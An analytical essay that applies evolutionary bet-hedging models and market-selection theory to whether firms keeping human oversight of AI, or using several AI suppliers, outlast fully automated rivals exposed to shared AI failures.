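The wet-year specialist has the highest arithmetic mean and would win if each plant had its own weather. Because all the plants share the same weather, the generalist displaces both specialists, even though its arithmetic mean is the lowest of the four. The diversifier displaces the generalist.

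The generalist is a conservative hedger, reducing the variance of each individual's success, here to zero. The diversifier instead reduces the correlation between individuals of its type. Each of its plants is a specialist and is as risky as any other specialist, with a variance in individual success of 0.042, slightly more than the wet-year specialist's 0.040. But in any year some of the plants suit the weather and some do not, so the correlation between them falls from 1 to about 0.01. Donaldson Matasci (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, describes these strategies as two ways of being a generalist, one for an individual and the other for a mixed set of individuals.

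Diversifying is less useful when individuals already face different conditions. Starrfelt and Kokko also consider years in which either a quarter or three-quarters of the sites are dry. The correlation between two specialists of the same type is then only 0.25. The best proportion of dry-year specialists falls from 44% to about 30%, which is closer to the all-wet type, the one with the best average. If the weather varied only from site to site, with the same mix every year, a large population would gain nothing from hedging.

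Starrfelt and Kokko regard conservative and diversifying hedging as two ends of a continuum. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, reply that in models with two kinds of year the generalist always loses to the diversifier, so these models do not explain how the two could be combined. In the rainfall example, the generalist loses partly because of the numbers chosen. A generalist that scored 0.797 every year would beat the diversifier in the table and still have a lower average than the wet-year specialist. But by Heller and Nehama's theorem, even that generalist would lose to a type made up mostly of generalists with a few specialists.

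Haaland and colleagues also warn against counting every safe-looking choice as a hedge. They model a trait for which erring in one direction is much worse than erring in the other. For example, a bird that lays too early misses the peak in the food supply and loses the whole brood, while one that lays too late does only somewhat worse. Laying a little late raises the average number of surviving young, so selection favors it even without shared shocks. They call this insurance. Conservative hedging is any further delay that lowers the average but makes the total vary less from year to year. In their model, hedging added at most 27% to the insurance shift, and under 2% when conditions fluctuated most and diversifying accounted for most of the hedging.

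The same distinction applies to firms. In the running example, caution is insurance in this sense when the probability of failure is above 6.25%. The argument about shared shocks is needed only for caution that costs more than it saves on average.

### Oversight and mixed suppliers

Keeping people in charge of the work resembles conservative hedging, because each firm accepts slower growth in normal periods in return for a smaller loss in a failure. The results of firms that do this can still be perfectly correlated, since they all fall at the same time, but they fall less. The resemblance holds only if the people can keep the business running during a failure. If they can't, the firm has paid for oversight and grown more slowly, yet it loses as much as a firm without oversight.

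A market whose firms use different AI suppliers resembles the diversifying plant, because each firm takes the full risk of its own supplier and the correlation between firms is low. But the plant, like Heller and Nehama's mixed population, returns to the same proportions in every generation, whereas nothing restores the mix of suppliers among rival firms after one supplier fails.

Suppose that two AI suppliers each have an independent 5% chance of failing, and that using a second supplier costs nothing extra. A firm that divides its work equally between them has a growth factor of 1.10 when both work, 0.70 when one fails and 0.30 when both fail. If half the firms in a group use one supplier and half use the other, and the two halves start out equal in size, the group's total has the same three growth factors with the same probabilities.

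Both arrangements give the total a variance of 0.0152, but they reduce the risk through different terms of the equation. A firm with two suppliers has half the variance of an exposed firm, and the within-type correlation among such firms is 1. In the divided group, each firm has the full variance of 0.0304, but the within-type correlation is one half. A firm that spreads its work over two suppliers is therefore a conservative hedger, although people would ordinarily call it diversified.

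Over many periods, the two cases are no longer equivalent. After each failure, the firm with two suppliers can split its work evenly between them again, and if it always does so, its long-run growth factor is about 1.050. In the divided group, the failed supplier's customers stay smaller than the other firms. Each half has a long-run growth factor of 1.031, and so does the group as a whole.

Spreading work within firms can also make them more alike. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, a 2011 paper by Nicholas Beale, David Rand and Martin Nowak, examines this problem for banks. A bank that diversifies its holdings is less likely to fail, but if many banks diversify in the same way, they risk failing together. Making each bank safer may make the financial system more dangerous, as the Harvard Gazette's *a plan for better banking* (2011) explains.

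A second supplier helps a firm gain market share only from firms that lack one. If every firm split its work between the same two suppliers, each would survive a single fault better than a firm that relies only on the faulty supplier, but a fault in either supplier would affect all of them in the same proportion and leave their market shares unchanged. If half the firms relied entirely on one supplier and half on the other, a fault would do far more damage to the firms it hit, and their customers could switch to the unaffected firms.

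## Can caution survive the calm periods before a shock?

A type's long-run growth factor describes its growth over an unlimited number of periods in a market with unlimited room. In the running example, this factor is 1.05 for cautious firms and 1.031 for exposed firms that fail together. But exposed firms grow faster than cautious firms in every period without a failure. If the first failure comes late, few or no cautious firms may be left to benefit from it.

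### How much ground caution loses while it waits

Each calm period multiplies the ratio of cautious to exposed business by 1.05/1.10, or about 0.955. After 40 calm periods the ratio is about 16% of its starting value, so cautious firms that began with half the market hold 13.5% of it. A failure then multiplies the ratio by 3.5 (1.05/0.30), which raises their share to only 35%.

Even if failures have a 5% chance per period, there is about a 13% chance that the next 40 periods will all be calm, and the average wait to complete such a run is about 136 periods.

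Cautious firms gain about as much ground in one failure as they lose in 27 calm periods, so they fall behind in the long run if failures come less often than about once in 28 periods. In the example failures come once in 20 periods, so cautious firms eventually pull ahead, though this can take a long time. The table gives the chance that cautious firms have less business than exposed firms after a given number of periods, if both start with the same amount.

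| Periods elapsed | Chance that cautious firms are behind |
|---|---|
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 200 | 21% |
| 500 | 6% |

Cautious firms are behind exactly when failures have so far averaged fewer than one per 28 periods. A manager who estimates the risk from such a record will conclude that caution isn't worthwhile. In about a quarter of possible histories, the record will still be misleading after 100 periods, which is 25 years if a period is three months.

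Cautious firms can survive falling behind if the market can expand without limit. Their business still grows sevenfold over 40 calm periods, so they can wait for a failure. If the market has limited room, they can't stay open once their shrinking share falls below what one firm needs. A failure multiplies the ratio of cautious firms' business to other firms' business by 3.5, but that doesn't help if no cautious firms are left.

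The order of events also matters when a market has limited room. Suppose a market has room for ten firms of similar size, half of them cautious at the start, and goes through 60 calm periods and three failures. If a failure follows every 20 calm periods, the cautious share never falls below 28% and ends at about 72%. If all 60 calm periods come first, the share falls to 5.8% before the first failure. That is less than one firm out of ten, so there could be no cautious firms left by then. In an unlimited market, both sequences would end with the same cautious share.

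How much caution survives a long calm depends heavily on its running cost. If cautious firms grew by 8% a period instead of 5%, 40 calm periods would leave the ratio at 48% of its starting value, and one failure would make up for about 70 calm periods. If they grew by only 2%, the ratio would fall to about 5% of its starting value after 40 periods. Real firms also differ in cash reserves and investor patience, and their staff may lose skills they seldom use.

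### How often failures come and how many firms they hit

A failure that hits only some of the exposed firms does less to restore the cautious firms' share. Haaland and Botero (2019), in *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes*, use a formula that takes the ordinary average within a bad period, over the individuals that the event hits and those it spares, and then multiplies the results across periods. The table applies this formula to the firm example, assuming that each failure hits a fresh random selection of exposed firms and spares all the cautious ones.

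| Exposed firms hit by each failure | Exposed type's growth factor in a failure | Caution wins in the long run if failures come at least once in |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 27.9 periods |
| 75% | 0.50 | 16.9 periods |
| 50% | 0.70 | 9.7 periods |
| 25% | 0.90 | 4.3 periods |

If each exposed firm's own risk stays at 5% per period, wider failures must come less often. Failures that hit every exposed firm come once in 20 periods, and cautious firms come out ahead in the long run. Failures that hit half of the exposed firms come once in 10 periods, and cautious firms fall narrowly behind. Failures that hit a quarter come once in 5 periods, and cautious firms fall clearly behind. So for a given risk to each firm, the failures that most favour caution in the long run also have the longest calm periods between them.

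Simulations of microbes also support hedging against widespread disasters. *Courting disaster* (Ratcliff, Hawthorne and Libby, 2014) modelled organisms that exist in one of two states, where each disaster kills everything in one state in the patches it strikes. One lineage switched state at every division, so it always had members in both. Its rival switched more rarely, in some runs only once in 1,000 births. The total population stayed at a million but was divided into anywhere from one to 10,000 patches, which suffered disasters independently. The fast switcher's advantage was greatest when the whole population lived in a single patch and was exposed to the same disasters.

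Frequent disasters also helped the fast switcher. Ratcliff and colleagues simulated patches of 10 and 10,000 organisms with a 1% or 10% chance of disaster per time step. The fast switcher won in all four combinations. It won most quickly in small patches with frequent disasters, where the slow switcher often had no members in the other state when a disaster came.

In this model, fast switching carries no penalty unless a disaster strikes, so a calm period doesn't harm the lineage that hedges. Firms, however, pay for oversight or a second supplier all the time, and that expense makes waiting for a shock dangerous.

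### When the hedgers disappear first

Haaland and Botero's main simulation modelled populations of up to 5,000 birds nesting beside a river. Predators take a larger share of chicks from higher nests, but a flood destroys every nest below 40% of the maximum height. The cautious strategy is to nest just above the flood line, which reduces success in a dry year by 40% compared with nesting on the ground. The populations evolved for 2,000 generations, with 100 runs for each combination of conditions.

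High nesting evolved when floods were frequent and hit most of the population, and when each bird nested only a few times in its life. But when floods hit everyone and came in only 5% of years, populations of birds that nested once or twice often died out. Ground-nesting mutants outcompeted the high nesters during the long dry intervals, and the next flood left too few birds for the population to survive.

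This can happen quickly with the same numbers. If half of the 5,000 birds nested at the flood line and half on the ground, each dry year would multiply the ratio of high to low nesters by 0.6. After 17 dry years, fewer than one high nester would be left on average, while floods come only once in 20 years. If birds nest only once, a flood that hits everyone leaves ground nesters with no offspring, so their long-run growth factor is zero, the lowest possible. They still displace the high nesters during the dry years, and the whole population then dies out in the flood.

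Haaland and Botero also changed the floods suddenly after the 2,000 generations. Populations that had evolved to ignore floods were vulnerable when floods became more frequent or more widespread. The hedging populations coped with those changes but were vulnerable to higher floods, because they nested just above the old waterline. A firm whose fallback can cover an afternoon's outage would be similarly vulnerable to an outage that lasted a month.

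Libby and Ratcliff (2019) found that hedgers can disappear even when disasters are common, in *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging*. They used the same two-state organisms, this time in a single population of 1,000 competing for limited room. Each time step had a 10% chance of a disaster that killed every cell in one state. Some of the remaining cells then died at random, and the survivors reproduced until there were 1,000 again.

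Each type of switcher was first tested alone for 100,000 steps. Lineages whose offspring switched state 10% of the time died out in fewer than 1% of runs, while those that switched 2.5% of the time or less always died out. A slow-switching lineage dies out when one disaster kills all its cells in one state and the next disaster kills the rest before they have produced any cells in the missing state.

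Competition reversed the result whenever disasters tended to repeat. If disasters keep killing A cells, a slow switcher soon consists almost entirely of B cells and loses little, while a fast switcher keeps producing A cells that die. The slow switcher takes over the limited space and the fast one disappears, leaving a population that cannot survive a change of target. Libby and Ratcliff call this evolutionary suicide. If each disaster has a 90% chance of repeating the last one's target, the target changes once in ten disasters on average, which gives the B cells a calm period of about 100 steps. When disasters had no tendency to repeat, the switching rate that grew fastest in the short term was also the safest.

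Something similar could happen to firms that hedge by dividing their work between two AI suppliers. A string of failures at one supplier would favour firms that had moved all their work to the other. Those firms might crowd out the ones that still used both before the second supplier had its first serious failure. This inference from the microbe model depends on failures coming in runs.

### Luck in small populations

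Chance matters a lot in a small population, even without a disaster. Proulx and Day (2001), in *What can Invasion Analyses Tell us about Evolution under Stochasticity*, point out that biologists first derived the geometric mean as a measure of success for infinite populations, where the long-run outcome is certain. In a finite population, a type with the higher geometric mean can still die out because a few of its members happen to leave no offspring.

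Such accidents can reverse the direction of selection. In *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024) simulated hedgers with randomness in reproduction, in the environment and in which trait each individual develops. The same hedger could be disfavored in a small population and favored in a larger one, even though its geometric mean fitness was the same in both. The reversal also appeared when they used published data on a poppy whose seeds germinate at varying times and a *Salmonella* bacterium that can persist through antibiotic treatment.

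A likely reason is that small populations lose one type too soon. If ten plants share a field and a bad year comes once a century, chance will usually eliminate one type or the other within a few decades. Until then the plants experience only good years, in which hedging is purely a disadvantage. *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* (King and Masel, 2007) likewise warns that when an environment is rare enough, selection may be too weak for the best hedging strategy to evolve, and calculates how the conditions for it to evolve depend on population size.

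This seems to contradict Ratcliff and colleagues, who found the strongest selection for hedging in small patches. The results probably differ because their hedger gives up nothing in good times, so a small population only makes its rival more fragile. When hedging is a disadvantage in good times, a small population also makes the hedger more likely to vanish before its protection is needed. Many markets have fewer than ten large competitors, which makes this second case more relevant to firms.

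The speed of environmental change matters for the same reason. Calvo, Muñoz and Galla (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, calculated the chance that one newcomer's descendants take over a population of fixed size as conditions switch between two states. Slow switching favoured newcomers with highly variable payoffs, because one long spell of good conditions can be enough for them to displace everyone else, leaving no cautious types to recover when conditions worsen.

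Calvo and colleagues also found that a newcomer with a higher average payoff than the residents usually does better to give up some of that payoff for stability. One with a lower average payoff may do better to gamble, since it would gradually decline if its performance were steady.

Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito obtained a similar result for whole populations in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (2025). They simulated populations that started with 100 individuals and had a growth factor that varied at random between two values. In one set of simulations, they held the geometric mean at 0.95 and the lower value at 0.80, and raised the upper value. More populations survived for 100 generations when growth fluctuated more. A population that shrank by exactly 5% every generation would fall from 100 to less than one in that time, whereas a fluctuating one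 can survive through a run of high-growth generations.

Variability helped here only because the populations were already shrinking. When the researchers held the arithmetic mean slightly above 1, more variation lowered the chance of survival. In a third set, individuals divided their offspring between a safe habitat and a risky one. The geometric mean was highest with about 85% of offspring in the risky habitat, but the best split for survival depended on how many generations passed before the count.

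Okabe and colleagues modelled each population separately, without competitors, so they did not measure how long a cautious type would survive in competition with an exposed one. Their result does suggest that a cautious firm whose business is shrinking, and that expects to close before the next failure, may improve its chances by giving up its caution.

### More competitors and riskier winners

The number of competing strategies may matter as well as the number of competitors. In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, Wu and Pulcu (2026) simulated agents that chose repeatedly between two gambles. The agents' strategies differed in how they valued large rewards and how they treated probabilities, and strategies that earned more gained a larger share of the population. With 15 strategies, tested in 10,000 environments of 100 generations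 each, the risk-neutral strategy did best when agents usually chose the option they valued more, but a risk-seeking strategy did best when their choices were erratic. Wu and Pulcu then entered 1,000 randomly generated strategies in each environment, and most of the winners were risk-seeking.

This simulation is weak evidence about shared failures because a strategy's growth depends on the average payoff of its choices, so no single event harms all its users at once. The risk-seeking strategies won because they tracked the difference in value between the two options more precisely, so their agents chose the worse option less often.

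Having many competing firms could still work against caution in a simpler way. If firms differ by many small degrees in how much oversight they keep, those with the least will lead the market after a long calm period. The more levels of oversight there are among firms, the less oversight the leaders are likely to have.

### An experiment with a fungus

At least one experiment has directly tested whether selection follows the geometric mean. In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa*, Graham, Smith and Simons (2014) used a fungus whose spores, like the seeds of a desert annual, can germinate at once or stay dormant. They let the fraction of spores that stayed dormant evolve under five regimes that differed in how often unpredictable bad years occurred.

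They chose this set-up because two principles predict different outcomes. If selection maximises the arithmetic mean, dormancy should disappear when fewer than half of the years are bad. If it maximises the geometric mean, the dormant fraction should rise in proportion to the frequency of bad years, as the biologist Dan Cohen predicted in 1966.

The experiment covered 12 genetic lineages and 88 samples that evolved independently. The final dormant fraction was proportional to the frequency of bad years. The dormant fraction rose in samples that started with too little dormancy and fell in those that started with too much, so it is unlikely that laboratory conditions simply favoured dormant spores.

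The result is strong evidence against the arithmetic mean as a guide to evolution under shared shocks, but weaker evidence for the geometric mean, because other measures of long-term success also predict hedging. For example, *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing the mean of log growth by its standard deviation. The paper reports that this measure gives qualitatively similar predictions to the geometric mean, and that existing data on hedging are not comprehensive enough to show which is better.

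The experiment also concerns a fungus that hedges by mixing dormant and active spores, whereas a cautious firm and an exposed rival are separate competitors, and one can drive the other out of the market. The fungus evolves the right amount of dormancy after several bad years, but cautious firms have to survive until the first shock, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether they can.

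### Why maximising log growth can still be right

In *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, Tal and Tran (2020) defend the standard rule of choosing the strategy with the highest expected log growth. They compare two lineages over a limited number of generations and score each by its chance of finishing larger than the other without first falling below an extinction threshold. If both lineages follow the rule, neither can improve its chance by switching strategies. No other single strategy has this property, which holds for any number of generations as long as the risk of extinction is low.

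The lineages in this contest start with randomly varying sizes so that tiny differences in growth do not decide the winner. In the firm example, exposed firms that start at the same size as cautious ones have a 59% chance of being ahead after 28 periods. But most of that probability comes from histories with exactly one failure, in which the exposed firms lead by only about 0.3%. A small random difference in starting size would reverse many of those leads.

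Tal and Tran note that against a rival that does not follow the rule, another strategy can be the most likely to finish ahead, depending on the rival and the number of generations. They also prove that the better strategy eventually takes a permanent lead, but in one simulated comparison the lead last changed after more than 500 generations.

Complete caution isn't optimal under the rule either, since the best mixture in the firm example is 28% exposed. Gamblers who use the same rule often bet less than the amount it gives, because betting the full amount can cause severe temporary losses and they can only estimate the odds. A firm that guesses how often AI fails has the same two reasons to keep more oversight than the rule implies.

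The requirement that cautious firms be unlikely to die out is the main link to the bleaker models, in which they do die out before the shock comes. It is harder to meet in a small market. Suppose that firms stay about the same size, so that a type loses share by losing firms. If 500 of 1,000 firms are cautious at the start, about 135 are left after 40 calm periods and nine after 100. If five of ten are cautious, about one is left after 40 calm periods, and a single bankruptcy or change of management could remove it before the failure comes.

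## Do markets select among firms as nature selects among lineages?

The biological result depends on four conditions: types differ, their practices persist or spread by copying, growth compounds, and types that do badly shrink or disappear. Firms meet each condition only in part. Their practices may not persist, for example, because a new manager can turn a cautious firm into an exposed one in a week, whereas a desert annual inherits its dormancy and cannot drop it.

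### Survival without good judgement

Economists have long argued that competition sorts firms roughly as nature sorts organisms. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them foresighted. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again.

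In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that firms that happen to act as profit maximisers will prosper and expand, while other firms will lose resources and survive only if outsiders supply more. On this argument, economists could assume that firms maximise profit even if no manager does the calculation. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) calls this kind of argument the market selection hypothesis.

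The petrol example suggests how a shared failure could reward firms that kept human oversight for no good reason, or by accident. But stranded travellers can wait in their cars, while cautious firms may close during a long period without a shared failure. Selection works only if both cautious and less cautious firms are still in the market when the failure happens.

Alchian uses two tests of success, which can give different results after a shared failure. The first is absolute, because firms that lose money disappear. The second compares the remaining firms with their actual competitors. If every firm loses 70% of its business, the objection is right that their relative positions stay the same. But some firms may still go bankrupt, and those with larger reserves are then more likely to survive, whether or not they kept human oversight.

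Long survival is weak evidence of good policy. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair tosses once a second for eight hours a day and stops when the early winner loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. Similarly, a firm exposed to shared failures may have lasted for decades only because no such failure occurred.

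### What firms pass on

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that routines play the role in firms that genes play in biology. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as approving a loan or checking an invoice, and it can outlast the people who carry it out. Human oversight is partly a routine. A firm that opens a new branch usually uses its existing checking procedures there, so the practice spreads as the firm grows.

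Nelson and Winter also modelled firms that expand by reinvesting their earnings. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) explain that this model has fixed prices and gives all firms the same technology, so one type of firm is always the fittest and eventually dominates. When firms face shared failures, no type is always the fittest, because exposed firms do best in normal periods but cautious firms do best in a failure.

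Routines are less stable than genes. Blume and Easley find no clear economic counterpart to genetic transmission, and cite the biologist George Williams, who thought that ideas spread more like diseases than like genes. A firm can pick up a practice from a rival, a consultant or a software vendor, so caution can disappear from a market even if every firm that practiced it stays in business.

Practices also compete inside firms. Fresh Economic Thinking's *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* gives an example with two departments. Each can choose a project that earns it 20 but costs the other department 15, or one that earns 10 and harms nobody. Each department does better with the harmful project whatever the other does, yet the firm earns 10 if both choose it and 20 if neither does. Dropping oversight could work the same way if one department saves the wages of its checkers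 and another deals with the errors. The firm could then lose its oversight even in a market that would have rewarded keeping it.

A reader commenting on the piece adds that evolution works well when feedback is fast and the environment is fairly stable. Feedback is fast for everyday automation errors but slow for a shared failure that comes once in 20 periods, and the technology may change several times before the next one.

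### Kelly's rule and the traders who end up with the wealth

The case for caution under shared risk has a close parallel in gambling. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) considered a gambler who receives the results of evenly matched contests in advance, over an unreliable wire. If each tip is right with probability *q*, betting everything each time maximises expected capital, but the gambler loses it all the first time a tip is wrong. Betting a fraction 2*q* − 1 of current capital each time maximises the expected logarithm of capital.

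Suppose the tip is right 60% of the time. A gambler who stakes everything on each of ten bets will end with about six times the starting capital on average, but has a 99.4% chance of going broke. If the gambler instead stakes 20% each time, the capital grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. Kelly showed that a gambler who does this will, with probability 1, eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead.

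Kelly's rule is the log-growth rule from biology applied to money, so it recommends the same mixture of exposed and cautious business in the running example. Kelly says the rule can be applied outside gambling only if people can reinvest their profits and vary how much they put into each option. A chain with many branches can meet the second condition, but a firm that must automate everything or nothing cannot.

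Unlike Kelly's gambler, who faces fixed odds, investors who trade with one another move prices with their own bets. Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that selection still works through growth in this setting. If one trader's rule always gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader eventually holds all the wealth, and prices are what they would be if nobody else traded. A trader achieves this by saving at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and dividing the savings among possible events in proportion to their true probabilities.

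Suppose two traders bet each period on whether a shared AI failure will happen, and the true chance is 5%. Ann puts 5% of her savings on failure and 95% on no failure, while Bob puts 1% and 99%. Ann's wealth falls by about 4% relative to Bob's in a normal period but rises fivefold in a failure. If both save the same share of their wealth, hers grows by an average of about 4% a period relative to his over many periods. But if Ann saves 90% of her wealth each period and Bob saves 95%, Bob's wealth grows faster despite his worse forecast. A firm that judges the risk of failure correctly can likewise lose to a mistaken rival that reinvests more.

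Blume and Easley point out that being rational is not enough either. Rational investors who prefer more or less risk than the log rule prescribes can lose everything to traders whose behaviour fits no rational plan. High expected returns also do not ensure survival. Overconfident traders can earn more on average because they take extra risk, much as exposed firms have the higher arithmetic mean in the running example.

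Later work by Alvaro Sandroni and by Blume and Easley reached a different conclusion for complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible event. If traders are equally patient and choose their savings to suit their own beliefs, those with accurate beliefs survive, whatever their attitudes to risk. Such selection would reward firms for estimating the chance of failure correctly rather than for disliking risk. When some claims can't be traded, accurate traders can disappear. Over-optimists may push asset prices so high that accurate traders choose to spend more now and save less.

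Firms deciding how much oversight to keep are closer to the incomplete case, because they cannot buy a contract for every way an AI model might fail. LeBaron (2007) gives another reason for doubt. In its simulated stock market, wealth moved to the best forecasting methods when all investors had logarithmic preferences, but with other preferences it settled on methods that were far from the best.

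### When profits leave the firm

Kelly ends with the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the dollar on whichever outcome has the highest expected return, because his gains add up instead of multiplying.

The same thing happens to a firm whose owners keep it at a constant size. Suppose the firm's size is 100, and the owners withdraw all its growth after each normal period and put in enough money to restore it to 100 after each failure. Over 100 periods with five failures, an exposed firm pays them 950 and needs 350 back, for a net 600. A cautious firm pays them 500. The owners do better by delegating, even if every exposed firm fails at once. Neither firm grows, so the choice has no effect on market share.

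This works only if the owners can and do replace what a failure destroys. If they leave the exposed firm at 30, its next normal period yields 3 instead of 10, and the loss compounds after all.

Most firms fall between these extremes, since their results add up for a while before they affect the base for future growth. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) simulated animals that chose between a safe payoff of 1.8 and a gamble that paid 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability. Payoffs added up over one to ten choices in a lifetime, and the total determined how many offspring each animal had, so success multiplied across generations.

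When every animal that gambled got the same result, animals that chose only once in their lives evolved to play safe. Those that chose ten times evolved to gamble almost always, because good and bad results largely cancelled out before they reproduced. With five choices, the two strategies did about equally well. When results were independent between animals, they evolved to gamble even with a single choice.

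A firm's equivalent of a lifetime is the time between decisions about how much to reinvest. If a shared model makes many small, unrelated errors in a quarter, the losses add up within the quarter, and the arithmetic mean is a good guide even though every user suffers them. A failure that drives away most of a firm's customers is different because the firm starts the next quarter as a smaller business.

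Dutta and Radner (1999) show in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* that a firm that maximises the expected value of its payouts eventually goes bankrupt. In their model, a firm earns random amounts, decides how much to pay its owners, and fails when its capital runs out. Additional capital earns less and less, so above some level the owners gain more from a payout than from further investment. The maximising firm therefore never lets its capital exceed that level, which means a long enough run of losses can always bankrupt it, and eventually one does.

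A firm that instead pays out a steady amount below its average earnings has a positive chance of surviving forever. If new firms differ enough in their policies, almost none of the firms left after a long time will have been maximising profits. Friedman concluded the opposite. But profit maximisers may not fail quickly, and the market might change beyond recognition before they do.

The profit maximiser in this model also changes its attitude to risk as its capital grows. With little capital it acts as if it cared only about survival, but near its maximum capital it chooses the highest average earnings, however variable. If firms behave like this, prosperous firms would be the most willing to give up oversight that lowers their average profit. The model does not include shared failures, so applying it to them is an inference, but it suggests that exposure to them could build up during a calm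 period even if no cautious firm closes.

### Luck that stays with a firm

Heller and Robson call risk heritable if luck is independent across families but passes from parent to offspring, as when a family lives in a good place or has a good foraging technique. Such luck speeds up growth, and the longer it lasts, the larger the effect.

In their example, a birth rate is 5% a year with probability 10% and otherwise zero, and nobody dies. Whether the risk to birth rates is shared or drawn afresh for each newborn, the population grows at the mean rate of 0.5%. If offspring keep their parents' rate and each individual redraws it once every ten years on average, growth is about 0.85% by Heller and Robson's formula. If individuals redraw only once a century on average, growth is about 4.1%, because most of the population then descends from the few who drew the 5% rate.

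A firm's luck with automation could be similar. One insurer's records may happen to suit an AI system, while another's contain odd cases that the system handles badly, and these differences may last for years. Suppose half the exposed firms have a 2.5% chance of failing per period and the other half 7.5%, independently of one another. The average risk is still 5%, but after 100 periods the exposed type has grown to about 1,125 times its starting size, compared with 339 times when every firm has the same risk. Such lasting differences make it even harder for cautious firms to keep up.

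But escaping failure so far does not protect a firm from failing later. If every exposed firm has a 5% risk of failure in each period, one that has had 30 good periods is larger than its rivals but no safer. And if firms share a model, they share any flaw in it until the supplier fixes it. Firms that expanded because the model suited their records are as vulnerable to its collapse as the others.

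Inherited luck becomes a shared risk once a few winners dominate, as with the lucky exposed firms described earlier. Heller and Robson simulated 3,000 individuals in 300 families. When individuals rarely moved between families, a couple of families came to make up most of the population, and the whole population eventually died out when those families' luck changed. With enough movement, no family made up more than about a tenth of the population, and the population kept growing.

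### Why badly run firms can survive

Selection weakens when a firm has no serious rival. Leoni (2008), in *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit*, modelled a monopolist that misjudges the shocks it faces. Its errors reduce its long-run profit but eliminate it only if its beliefs are extremely wrong. If even one competitor with accurate beliefs enters, the monopolist's profit falls to zero in the long run. So a monopolist that underestimates AI failures could keep doing so indefinitely.

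Firms with market power can also survive by harming others. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm may benefit from giving up some profit if this hurts its profit-maximising competitors more. A large exposed firm might cut its prices during a calm period until its cautious rivals close, leaving fewer competitors to take its customers when its automation fails.

Even in a competitive market, the most profitable practice depends on what other firms are doing. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modelled firms that can grow only from their own earnings. Profit maximisers drive out the rest under fairly general conditions, but as they grow, prices change, and so does the ranking of technologies. The market may cycle or fluctuate chaotically. Similarly, automated rivals can push prices down in normal periods, which makes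 oversight harder for cautious firms to afford. The running example leaves out this effect because its growth factors are fixed.

Outside money also weakens selection. In the running example, exposed firms shrink to 30% of their size in a shared failure. If investors immediately bring them back to about 43%, cautious firms no longer outgrow them in the long run. The previous owners may lose their stakes, but the firm and its practice continue. A loan helps less, because the firm has to repay it out of later growth.

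Investors can also support cautious firms through periods without shared failures. According to Blume and Easley, selection then acts on investors, and firms grow or shrink with their backers. If markets are incomplete, investors with mistaken beliefs can grow richer and keep inefficient firms going. Investors who back cautious firms face the same difficulty as those firms, because their returns look poor until a shared failure comes.

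### Copying rivals and thinking ahead

Imitation replaces selection when firms copy practices faster than they gain or lose business. Blume and Easley, writing about markets in general, say that people in a slow market such as housing in Ithaca, New York, may learn from one another faster than they trade, so learning has more influence on the long run. They expect shifts in wealth to matter more in well-developed financial markets.

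Even slow copying can reduce caution more than slower growth does. Suppose that 2% of cautious business switches to the exposed policy in every normal period. If cautious firms start with half the market, they have about 5% of it after 40 normal periods, compared with 13.5% if nobody switches. Managers may also have personal reasons to copy their rivals, which would speed up the switching.

After a failure, copying spreads caution instead. In the example, a shared failure raises the cautious share from 50% to 77.8% through selection alone, and if half of the remaining exposed business then adopts oversight, the share rises to 88.9%. But the firms that paid for oversight beforehand still have only 77.8%, and in the next failure they have no advantage over the firms that adopted it later. Copying can therefore spread caution while reducing the reward for adopting it early.

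Learning from rivals works best when failures are independent. If one firm's automation fails, the others can see what went wrong and restore their own checks before they suffer the same loss. In a shared failure, they all learn only after the damage is done. Firms that guard only against what has already hurt someone would therefore be badly protected against the first failure of a model they all use, even if they were well protected against the failures that often hit single firms.

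Managers can, in principle, use foresight to prepare for a failure their firms have never experienced, whereas a seed cannot prepare for a drought its ancestors never met. A manager can ask what would happen if the AI system stopped for a month, then keep staff trained or hold more cash. But the firm has to act on that forecast even though its own record may contradict it for decades. Caution survives without selection if many managers forecast well, but if only a few do, their firms still have to last until the failure.

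## When do the firms that survive a shared failure gain the market?

In the running example, cautious firms grow by a factor of 1.05 in both normal periods and failures. That growth rate is probably too low for a failure that stops most of their competitors, because customers need another supplier and bankrupt firms have to sell what they own. Both effects get stronger as more firms fail, so a survivor can gain more from one failure that hits nine rivals than from nine separate failures that hit one rival each.

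### Customers with nowhere else to go

Suppose each of ten firms serves 100 customers and has room for 20 more. If one firm fails, its 100 customers can choose among nine others with 180 free places. The survivors have to compete for these customers and gain about 11 each on average. If six firms fail, 600 customers want the 80 free places at the other four. Those four can fill every place and raise their prices, while 520 customers go without.

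In this example the survivors are already full after two failures, since 200 customers then want 160 places. Further failures let a survivor charge more but bring it no more customers unless it can expand. Customers who paid a high price in an emergency may also go back as soon as their old supplier is working again, and those who can wait may never switch.

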